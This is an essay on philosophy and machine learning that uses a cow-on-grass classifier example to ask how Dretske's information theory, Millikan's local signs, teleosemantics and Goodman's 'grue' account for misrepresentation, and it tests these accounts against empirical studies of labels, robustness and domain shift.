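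*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the insides of networks, applies the example to activations. These researchers often look for a direction that is active if and only if the input involves a horse. But a network's real horse direction might sometimes be active for cows at night because the network gets some pictures wrong. The researchers would then conclude that the direction had several meanings. One could even claim that neuron 221 of BERT means "song question" and is wrong about everything else, and correlations alone couldn't refute this.

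The frog is the standard example of the same problem in biology. Its visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at them. In a pond, most of these things are flies. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, its visual system has either mistaken the pellet for food or correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing.

### Information and channel conditions

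Fred Dretske tried to build meaning out of information. A signal r, writes Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain.

Dretske had several reasons for insisting on certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a cow (probability 0.91) and the information that it is ill (0.91), but not that it is an ill cow, since the probability of both might be only 0.83. Any lower threshold would also be arbitrary. And someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red. By Dretske's standard, a background that appears with the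 right animal 95% of the time carries no information about the animal.

In our example the response and the cows always occurred together, but Dretske also requires a lawful connection between two things before one carries information about the other. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, he says, a state that depends on an object being spherical need not carry the information that it is plastic. So if the cows stood on grass only because of where the photographer stopped the car, a response to the grass carries information about grass but not about cows. It might carry information about cows if there was a reason for the match, such as a farmer who lets only cows into the meadow.

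On Dretske's account, the probability is 1 only while certain background facts, which he calls channel conditions, stay fixed. A ringing doorbell means that someone has pressed the button, provided that the wires are intact and no demon is pressing it. Scarantino objects that common circumstances can spoil the signal too. Naughty children ring and run away, so the bell doesn't guarantee a visitor, and we can hardly treat the absence of children as a fixed background fact. Similarly, a cow detector's users could take the absence of camels for granted on a farm that has never had one, but not at a zoo. Listing the detector's channel conditions would therefore amount to describing its domain, and someone would have to decide which facts about that domain to take for granted.

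When the conditions fail, the detector's response isn't false information, because information in Dretske's sense is always true. He compares "false information" to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. To allow for error, he says that a state represents the information it acquired the job of carrying during learning. Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that this leads to a dilemma. If the state must have been perfectly correlated with its object during learning, errors can occur only in some other environment. That fits the camel example, but real learners also make mistakes during training, and a single false alarm there would disqualify the detector. If a weaker correlation is enough, then a state in a bird's brain may correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and dark moving specks, and nothing selects one of these as its meaning. Even the strict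 version doesn't determine what the cow detector represents, since the detector was perfectly correlated with both cows and grass.

### Quail tracks and pheasant tracks

Ruth Millikan thinks Dretske's standard excludes most of what animals need to learn from. In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), she argues that natural signs usually work only locally. For example, tracks of a certain shape can be a sign of quail in one wood and of pheasants in the next. An animal can learn about quail from the tracks as long as it keeps to the first wood or can tell which wood it is in.

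According to Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Millikan sets two conditions on such a sign. The correlation must hold for a reason, such as a causal link, and it must have been strong enough to influence how some creature uses the sign, through evolution or learning. The reason can be indirect. Some marine bacteria carry tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down into the oxygen-poor water they need, although the magnetic field and the lack of oxygen have separate causes. In the southern hemisphere the same magnets would lead them upwards, so the sign's domain is the northern hemisphere.

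On this account, green pixels were a local sign of cows on the training farms. On a farm that grazes camels, they are a sign of camels, and where both animals graze, they don't distinguish between the two. The sign only ever had a meaning relative to a domain, so it isn't false in the new place. The error was using it outside its domain without noticing the change. A classifier with fixed weights and no information about where a photograph comes from can't detect that change, so the developer who installs it has to keep track of the domain.

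### Where does the domain end?

Critics object that Millikan's account assumes locality when it should explain it. Suppose quail and pheasants live in different corners of the same wood. If the domain is the quails' corner, the tracks mean "quail". If it is the whole wood, they mean "quail or pheasant", and the disjunction problem returns. Similarly, the detector represents cows if its domain is the training farms, and animals on grass if its domain includes the camel's meadow. We can't choose the boundary by asking where the response correlates with cows, because that assumes the detector is about cows.

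The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines a related kind of information that also depends on a domain. Within some domain D, and for a common natural reason, R carries information about C if

chance(C | R) > chance(C | not R)

On the training farms, a cow, grass and a nearby fence were each more likely to be present when the cow detector responded. Its response therefore carried information about all three, even within that single domain.

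Millikan's condition about influence offers a partial reply. The relevant domain is the one in which the correlation actually shaped the use of the sign, a historical fact that nobody has to stipulate. For the classifier, that domain would be the training photographs. Stegmann points out a problem with this reply. If a correlation becomes information only for creatures whose history it has influenced, there is no information already in the world for them to find. Millikan eventually accepted something close to this. In *Natural Signs*, Millikan (2012) treats natural information as an affordance, an opportunity that the surroundings offer to a particular animal or species, and claims that this solves the problem of choosing a reference class.

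Discussing her differences with Daniel Dennett in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) admits that it is often indeterminate what evolution or learning has selected for, but maintains that the indeterminacy is local and quite narrow. For a frog this may be good enough, because it hardly matters whether it is detecting "fly" or "edible insect". The cow detector is a harder case. Its history explains why the camel's meadow is outside the domain, but cows and grass always occurred together inside the domain, so the history leaves open whether the detector's category is cows or grass, which is what we wanted to know.

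### What the detector is for

Teleosemantic theories explain error by analogy with malfunction. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it has stopped. Its thumping noise isn't a function because, unlike pumping, the noise doesn't explain why animals with hearts survived. In the same way, a state's function can be to indicate horses even when a cow triggers it.

In Millikan's version, what a state means depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The frog's prey-catching system functions to feed the frog, and it did so in the past when the visual signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means "frog food here now", and responding to the pellet is a mistake. Karen Neander and others give more weight to what the visual system can detect. They prefer to read the signal as "small, dark, moving thing", which makes the response to the pellet correct.

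In the classifier, the last layer uses the detector's response to raise the score for "cow". The response improved the classifier's answers during training because it tended to occur when cows were present. On Millikan's theory, it therefore means "cow", even though grass causes it, and the response to the camel is a mistake. In *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001), Millikan argues that a creature can represent one kind of thing without being able to tell it apart from another. On a theory like Neander's, the detector means "grass" and worked correctly, and the fault is in the last layer, which treats grass as evidence for cows. On either theory, a developer would repair the classifier by reducing its reliance on grass.

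Critics say that theories that define a state's meaning by its benefits assign strange meanings. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in whom a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped the kimu escape the snorf. On a benefit-based theory, the state would therefore seem to be about the absence of snorf, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it saw one. It seems equally odd to say that a detector of green pixels means "cow" when it has never responded to any part of a cow.

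Another objection is that the meanings would be too specific. A frog gets no benefit if the fly it catches is infected, or if a nearby crow eats the frog first, so the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive nothing that carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of producing signals about them. "Cow" passes this test for our detector, but only because green pixels did carry information about cows on the training farms. So in this case, her theory of what the detector is for depends on her account of local signs.

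### Does training count as selection?

Neander's early definition of biological function refers to an ancestor's reproductive success and the selection of its genotype, and classifiers have neither. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several broader views. Millikan and David Papineau allow functions that come from learning, Dretske appeals to conditioning, and Justin Garson suggests that selection may not require copying, only that some items persist while others don't.

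Gradient descent fits these views imperfectly, because it usually adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the error rather than selecting the best from a population of rival detectors. Still, the training history explains the result in the way these theories require, since a connection is strong because strengthening it brought the classifier's answers closer to the labels. I think that is enough to give the detector a function in the broader sense, but the function depends on the labels. If the labellers had marked every bison as a cow, training would have selected for "cow or bison", whatever the developers intended.

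Training can select for one property over another only if some training examples have one without the other, and in this training set cows and grass always appeared together. Someone who thinks the detector's category is "cow" could reply that the labellers were looking at the animals, and would have labelled a picture of a cow on sand "cow". That is true of the labellers, but no such picture ever affected the weights.

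A developer can avoid this problem by saying that the detector is for cows because she built it to find cows. That standard works for counting errors, but it doesn't help philosophers who want to explain meaning in physical terms, because it relies on the developer's thoughts, whose meaning also needs explaining. Philosophers disagree about how well physical theories of meaning have succeeded. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said that nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress.

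### Mistakes that a system can discover

A reader of the dialogue on misrepresentation proposes a test that doesn't mention functions. Someone who takes a cow for a horse in the dark expects to see a horse when the light comes on. If they see a cow, their expectation was wrong. If they had considered brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, "horse or cow at night" might have been a fair description of what they thought. The test works well for people, but an ordinary classifier only outputs a label, so there is no expectation to check.

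Buckner develops a similar idea into a theory, in which a representation is about whatever a learner would come to track more closely as it corrects its own wrong predictions. He intends this for whole agents that keep learning, so applying it to one detector goes beyond his claim. If the weights are frozen, there is no later correction and so no meaning of this kind. If training continues with photographs of cows on beaches, the detector will probably come to track cows more closely, which would make its response to the camel an error. But suppose two teams take identical copies of the classifier, and one keeps correcting it towards "cow" while the other retrains it to find grazing animals. The same response to the same camel would be a mistake in one copy and correct in the other, even before either had changed. Buckner ties meaning to the most likely stable future, which may help where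 a learner corrects itself, but a classifier's future depends mostly on what its owners decide.

### Green, grue and cow

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman showed that past examples always leave this kind of choice open. He called something "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

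Goodman argued that "grue" isn't artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He defined a second word, "bleen", as blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" mentions a date. Goodman concluded that logic alone can't tell us which words to use in predictions. We rely on words that have a record of successful use, which he called entrenched.

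The opening table has two kinds of picture that occurred in training and three that didn't. Since a category may include or exclude each of those three, 2³ = 8 categories fit the training photographs. Adding a labelled cow on sand would reduce these to four, but adding another thousand cows on grass would leave all eight. Real photographs vary in so many ways that no finite collection could leave only one category. A network ends up with one anyway because of its bias toward simple and available cues. This bias selects a category roughly as entrenchment does, but it has no connection with the history of our words.

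In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Cameron Buckner drew on Goodman to discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered photographs in this way and trained a new network on them, using the first network's wrong labels. The photographs looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns in the altered photographs must therefore also predict the right class in ordinary ones, which counts against the common view that a network fooled by them is plainly mistaken.

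Buckner takes such results to mean that some of these patterns may be real and predictive even though they look as arbitrary to us as "grue". They may also be artefacts of how the network processes images, but artefacts can be informative. A lens flare isn't part of the photographed scene, but someone who knows how flares arise can use it to work out where the sun was. The experiment with wrong labels doesn't show how far the patterns hold beyond the training source, because its ordinary test photographs came from that source too. Like the quail tracks, the patterns could be useful in one collection and misleading in another.

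### Death and stopped hearts

However we describe the detector, everyone agrees that the camel isn't a cow, but sometimes people's own category gives no clear answer. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) says that before the twentieth century people defined death as the stopping of the heart. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. A police AI that had learned this definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients, even though some of those patients are up and about the next day.

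Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for cases where the features that a label stood for no longer occur together, so the label applies less well. Their remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Doctors did this when they adopted brain death as the usual definition of death, and would have to do it again if someone learned to rebuild brains.

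The paper uses the same term for a classifier that learns from wolves on snow and foxes on grass and ends up telling white from green. I think we should distinguish the two cases. A wolf on grass is still a wolf, so labelled photographs of wolves in other places would help. A patient whose heart had stopped for an hour was more like a cross between a dog and a wolf, because labels couldn't help until someone had decided which feature of death mattered most. The instruction to keep as much of the meaning as possible doesn't settle this either. Keeping the permanence of death meant giving up the stopped heart as the criterion, and people presumably chose permanence because burial, inheritance and murder trials depend on it.

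Franklin and colleagues also claim that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features. Millikan would disagree, and argues in *Unicepts* that the names of most kinds have no definitions and refer directly to kinds in the world. A person's idea of such a kind is about whatever the person has been using it to collect information about. On this view, people before the twentieth century may have been thinking about the permanent end of life all along. The stopped heart would then have been a local sign of it that became unreliable when surgery improved. Or their idea may have been equivocal because they ran several things together, as people did with weight and mass before physicists separated them.

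Real kinds can also have unclear boundaries, and then the best label may depend on its purpose. A vet tracking a cattle disease might want cattle-bison hybrids counted as cows, while a conservationist trying to keep a bison herd pure might want them counted separately.

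## Do the philosophical accounts explain when a model's categories are domain-specific?

Suppose a pneumonia classifier fails at a new hospital, and someone explains that its category was tied to the old hospitals. That may be true, but people could say the same after any failure. A real explanation would let us make testable predictions about which of a classifier's categories will fail, in which domains and why.

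Harnad, Brunswik and Millikan wrote mainly about people and other animals, so their accounts may still be right about those even if they make wrong predictions about classifiers. Researchers can still test on classifiers what each account implies.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast classes (Harnad) | Changing the labels changes the features a network learns, even if the pictures stay the same | Features and robustness stay the same |
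| Cue validity (Brunswik) | Networks rely most on the cues that best predict the label in training | Networks prefer a worse cue |
| Local signs (Millikan) | A detector works as far as its correlation persists for the same reason, and tracking the domain helps | Knowing the domain makes no difference where the correlation has changed |
| Holism | Isolated parts are not enough for recognition | Networks recognise things from isolated parts |

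### Same pictures, different labels

Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained networks on the same ImageNet photographs with different labels. Some networks learned 30 basic categories, such as "dog" and "banana", and others learned only the 10 broader categories that contain them, such as "mammal" and "fruit". Training on broad labels weakened the distinctions between basic categories but did not remove them. The researchers averaged each category's feature vectors and assigned photographs from another collection to the closest average. A network trained on broad labels picked the right basic category 66% of the time, compared with 80% for one trained on basic labels. A linear classifier on the same features raised these figures to 80% and 87%.

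Labels also affected robustness. Networks that learned the broad categories before the basic ones handled altered pictures best, especially noisy and blurred ones. However, blurring a picture only roughly approximates the change to a new camera site.

How the categories are grouped also matters. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) used pictures of cats, dogs, cars and trucks from CIFAR-10. They trained one network to tell animals from vehicles directly. They trained another on all four classes and added its probabilities for "cat" and "dog" to get "animal". The finer labels never improved accuracy on this task, since paws and wheels are enough to solve it. The researchers then tried groupings that mix animals and vehicles, such as cats and trucks against dogs and cars, where a network has to tell cats from dogs anyway. Finer labels consistently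 helped when the grouped task and the four-class task needed largely the same boundaries. In an intermediate case, they helped only with small datasets. All the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so these results concern what networks learn rather than how well that learning transfers.

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, offer a theory of why finer labels can help. Most cats differ from most dogs in the shape of their ears, so a network trained with only the labels "cat" and "dog" can do well by learning about ears. It learns little about the look of a Persian cat's fur, which is rare among all the photographs. If "Persian" is a label, the fur is common within that class and the network learns it too. In their mathematical model, training with either set of labels leads to a very small error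 on easy pictures, but only the finer labels do so on hard pictures, which lack the common feature.

Their proof assumes almost no distribution shift, but it suggests a prediction about domains. If the cats at a new site usually have their ears hidden, most pictures there will be hard ones, and a network trained on coarse labels should do badly. In a related finding, *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020) reports that features learned for fine labels improve coarse classification, while training on coarse labels makes fine classification worse.

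The results closest to Harnad's account come from *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), which varied how strongly networks adapted their features to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Stronger adaptation improved accuracy on those classes, including on corrupted pictures. But in the most extreme setting, a linear classifier on the same features did much worse on the classes of CIFAR-100. We would expect this if the networks had kept only the features that distinguish the classes they were trained on.

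Even the choice of classes a network compares at each training step can matter. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) describes an experiment with training data in which some classes were much more common than others. A network normally compares every class at each step. When it compared only a random selection, it became less biased towards common classes. The researchers suggest that a smaller selection leaves out most of the common classes that would otherwise compete with a rare one.

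### Do the labels matter at new camera sites?

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tested how training labels affect robustness to a real change of domain. They trained networks on ImageNet, then trained them further to identify 182 species in wildlife photographs, and measured their effective robustness on photographs from new cameras. They varied the ImageNet labels between experiments by merging the 1,000 classes into broader ones.

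| Number of ImageNet classes | Effective robustness at new cameras |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest |
| 232 | Slightly lower |
| 85 or 37 | No further decline |
| 17 | Noticeably lower again |
| 5 | Still well above that of networks without ImageNet training |

The direction fits the contrast-class account, but the effect is small for such a large change in the labels. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) reports a similar levelling-off on CIFAR-100, where finer labels brought almost no improvement once there were more than about 15 coarse classes. The number of pictures had a larger effect on Ramanujan and colleagues' networks. Training on 5,000 ImageNet pictures gave roughly no benefit, while 25,000 gave a substantial one. With the total fixed at 60,000 pictures, using four times as many classes worked as well as using four times as many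 pictures per class.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the account. They trained some networks only on ImageNet's animals and others only on its inanimate objects, with about 600,000 pictures in each case. Both groups were equally robust at the new cameras, even though the task involved only animals. Stray animals in the object pictures probably don't explain this, since only 1.1% of a checked sample had both animal and object labels.

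A follower of Harnad could reply that every network eventually learned the same 182 species, so its final categories had the same contrast classes. The experiment tests which features make a good starting point, whereas Harnad's account concerns the features that finally define a category. The experiment also covers only one kind of shift. According to *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), some pretrained models gain substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none of 55 gained more than 1.80% on ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt version of the original test set.

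The most direct test would be to train one network on cows and camels and another on cows, camels and a lookalike such as bison, using the same cow photographs, then check whether only the second responds to manes. Researchers could also predict in advance that the first network would label bison as cows but still recognise cows on the ranch. None of these studies includes such a test, so their results support the general claim that labels shape features, but not yet the claim that a network failed in a particular case because its training lacked an alternative category.

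### Does reliance follow predictivity?

Brunswik's account fits much of what networks do. The models that Burgert and colleagues studied relied on colour in medical images and on texture in aerial ones, as we would expect if different cues are useful in each field. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) concludes from the practical success of neural networks that they often come close to the best possible predictor for their training domain. Such a predictor would use each cue to the extent that it improved prediction.

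Predictivity alone doesn't determine which features a network relies on. Hermann and colleagues' networks relied more on a less predictive cue when it was easier to extract, and Zhang and colleagues found that networks can even learn features unrelated to the label.

One could repair the account by saying that networks use the most valid cues *available to them*. This version makes predictions only if we measure availability independently of which cues the network uses, for example with the amplification factor in Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data.

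The lens model is more useful once researchers have measured how much a network relies on each cue. It can then help predict how well the network will do in a new domain. But this requires the network to respond to the cues as it did before, and a new domain can contain inputs that never occurred in training. Freiesleben points out that the best predictor isn't defined for inputs with zero probability, so a network has to extrapolate.

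### Telling a model which domain it is in

If tracks mean quail in one wood and pheasants in another, it should help to know which wood one is in. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, work out when this is true of classifiers. They compare a pooled classifier, which receives only the input, with an informed classifier, which also receives some description of the domain. If R is the lowest error rate that each kind of classifier can achieve, then

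E[γ · 1(disagree)] ≤ R_pooled − R_informed ≤ P(disagree)

The term 1(disagree) is 1 when the two best classifiers give different answers and 0 otherwise. The margin γ is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, given the input and the description. Information about the domain therefore helps most when it often changes the answer and makes the new answer much more likely than the alternatives.

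Suppose that 60% of the tracks come from the first wood, where 90% belong to quail, and 40% come from the second, where 80% belong to pheasants. Quail made 62% of all the tracks, so the best rule for someone who doesn't know the wood is to always say "quail", which is wrong 38% of the time. Someone who knows the wood is wrong only 14% of the time. The two people disagree about the 40% of tracks in the second wood, where the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The lower limit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which equals the difference between the error rates, as it always does with two classes.

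On the usual image benchmarks, a picture's correct label doesn't depend on its domain. A dog is labelled "dog" in both photographs and paintings, so an ideal classifier gains nothing from knowing the style. Zhu and colleagues think this is why ordinary training on pooled data is hard to beat. They cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no specialised method beat it by more than 1%. Domain information is more useful in language tasks. People may disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, for example, and an annotator's age may help predict the label. Zhu and colleagues report that their experiments on language and images support the theory.

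The theorem is about the best possible classifier, which can use the whole picture, so local signs could still matter when real networks classify photographs. A network that relies on the ground could benefit from information about whether a photograph was taken on a cattle farm or a camel farm, while one that recognises cows by their shape would gain less. Researchers could test this form of Millikan's prediction by giving the same domain information to both kinds of network.

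A model's inputs often come without a label for their environment, but the model may be able to infer it from other inputs. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) train a network on sequences of examples, with each sequence drawn from a single environment. The network predicts each label from the current input and the earlier, unlabelled inputs in the sequence. They prove that it behaves like the pooled classifier when there are no earlier inputs. As it receives more inputs from a training environment, its performance approaches that of a classifier fitted to that environment, provided that the inputs reveal the relevant facts about it. They also report significant improvements in new environments. Context R-CNN applies a similar idea, using other frames from the same wildlife camera.

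Unlabelled inputs can't reveal every change, though. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for new environments assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of inputs, and it holds only if the new environment is closer to one of the training environments than to a copy of any of them with the two classes swapped. An environment and its swapped copy can look identical without labels. If pheasants made all the quail-shaped tracks in a third wood, and quail made all the pheasant-shaped ones, a hunter could study the tracks there for weeks without noticing anything unusual.

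Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, use descriptions of the domains instead. They learn a separate function for each training domain and, in a new domain, give more weight to the functions from related domains. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this works better than weighting all the functions equally. A description could warn the hunter about the third wood, but only if it mentioned something connected with the birds.

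All three studies test whether tracking domains helps, but none tests Millikan's condition that the correlation must persist *for the same reason*, which may be the more useful part of her account. Suppose that a metal token on the scan and a shadow on the lung predict pneumonia equally well at two hospitals. The correlations alone give no reason to prefer either cue. But someone who knows that the token identifies the hospital with more pneumonia patients, and that the infection causes the shadow, can predict which cue will fail at a third hospital. Researchers could test this by asking people who know how the data arose to rank the cues before any data arrive from the new hospital.

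### Parts, wholes and sets of categories

The simple form of holism is wrong about classifiers, because BagNets classify most ImageNet photographs from small, isolated patches. A holist can claim at most that recognition from parts fails sooner in new domains.

A different kind of holism fits the evidence better. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that we may be unable to understand a network's concepts one at a time, because the whole list of classes shapes them. Fur and paws are useful for recognising both cats and dogs, so a network can use the same features for both. Horns are worth learning if "cow" is on the list, but they don't help much in telling cats from dogs. Features also compete for limited space in the network, which may be why some units respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars.

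Räz compares this with colour words. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that languages divide colours in ways that closely match a calculated trade-off between accuracy and the number of words. In a language with few colour words, each covers a wider range, so explaining the boundaries of one word requires considering the others. Räz admits that researchers lack good ways to study such systems inside networks, but the experiments with labels show that the features for one category depend partly on the other categories. In this form, holism makes much the same prediction as Harnad's account.

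### Do networks have our concepts?

The accounts also leave open which parts of a network have meaning. Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, assigns content to patterns of activation across a whole layer rather than to single units, because training adjusts these patterns to perform the task. He argues that a basic network learns to connect particular regions of its input to particular outputs. To a first approximation, the right answer in one region is not evidence of the right answer in another. If so, we should expect a category learned from photographs to fail on sketches unless something links the two. Shea notes that designers build in some links, such as the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. His account therefore suggests which kinds of shift are safer, though it doesn't predict how a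 network will respond to a given new region.

Freiesleben is also sceptical that single units represent human concepts. In his view, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or changing it affects what the network can do with the concept. He applies this standard to a well-known study by Bau and colleagues, who compared the areas of a picture where a unit was active with the areas people had marked as, for example, "airplane". They counted a match when the overlap was at least 4% of the combined area, and even the best units they showed reached only about 30%. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane", and in a follow-up study, removing units lowered performance on a class by only about 8% on average.

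Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but don't store them in single units. Researchers can also use his two conditions to test for domain-specificity, by checking both in each domain. The living-room feature, for example, was active for the right texts in English but not in French.

Even a perfect match would not establish what a unit represents. Bau and colleagues studied networks that had learned to classify scenes such as hangars, and some units seemed to detect aeroplanes. Räz points out that such a unit may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which is how an aeroplane usually looks. This is the disjunction problem again. As a partial remedy, he proposes that researchers combine several methods and use synthetic pictures. Pictures of tubes that aren't aeroplanes would rule out some interpretations.

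*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) gives the most explicit account of concepts that work only within limits. Roughly, a part of a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as a concept in all those tasks but not in some task outside the set. If we replace "tasks" with "domains", this is close to the definition of a domain-specific category. But the definition doesn't predict where a category will fail, because we may discover the limits of the set only by observing failures. Boge does suggest where to look for them. A person's concept of a dog is connected to concepts of legs, fur and ears, and a proxy may lack some of these connections. We should expect failures when a task is changed so that success depends on the missing connections.

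The second half of his title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' body language. Boge worries about the opposite case, where a network succeeds by using reliable features that people can't recognise. He discusses AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. In a 2020 competition, two-thirds of its predictions were as accurate as experiments, but he quotes a member of another protein project who said this hadn't directly increased their understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

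This limits how far Millikan's account can help. To judge whether a correlation will persist for the same reason, someone has to know what the cue is and why it goes with the class. If nobody can recognise the cue, developers can only test the network in more domains.

Philosophers of knowledge face a related difficulty with reliability. On one view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, but the same process can belong to many types. A classifier's answer "cow" may come from a process that is right 95% of the time on farms and 60% of the time in all outdoor photographs, and the process itself doesn't determine which figure to use. In *Beyond Generalization* (2023), Freiesleben and Thomas Grote treat robustness as relative too, defining it as the stability of some target, such as accuracy, under specified changes to something else, such as the source of the images. On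 this definition, it makes no sense to call a classifier robust without specifying both the target and the changes.

### Is it all just statistics?

A sceptic could say that none of this philosophy is needed. Freiesleben himself asks whether neural networks are "just estimators of conditional densities", and Boge considers the view that they are only functions fitted to data. Each account also has a statistical equivalent. A contrast class is the set of negative examples, cue validity is a correlation, and a local sign is a relation between inputs and labels that differs between domains. Holism is the claim that the effects of separate parts are not additive.

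The statistical versions are also more precise. Zhu and colleagues' theorem quantifies how much domain information can help, and Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits the error in a new domain, though the limit is usually too loose. Statistical work also identified the role of availability, which Brunswik's account leaves out. If the aim is to predict a classifier's accuracy at a new hospital, the sceptic is largely right.

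Boge replies that a human body is, biochemically, just a very complicated molecule, yet it has remarkable abilities. This shows that describing a network in terms of concepts could be useful even if everything in the network is a calculation, but we would still need evidence that it is useful.

A better reply is that we can't apply statistics until someone has decided what counts as an error. The error rates in Zhu and colleagues' theorem depend on a set of labels and on how often each domain occurs. Zhang and colleagues define core features as those that correlate with the label in every distribution in a chosen set. If the set includes only farms where cows stand on grass, grass is a core feature. Adding a beach makes grass a background feature, even though the network hasn't changed. As Freiesleben notes, we also choose how serious an error is. We can treat mistaking a leopard for a cheetah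 as less serious than mistaking it for an elephant, or count the two equally.

The philosophical accounts make these choices explicit, but a developer still has to make them. Philosophers disagree about what a frog's visual signal means, so their accounts are unlikely to give her a single answer about her cow detector. What she decides the detector is for affects the error rate she reports. Suppose it labels 1,000 photographs "cow", of which 900 show cows and 100 show bison, and the people who labelled the training data always called bison cows. Its error rate on these photographs is zero if it is meant to reproduce their labels and 10% if it is meant to find cows.
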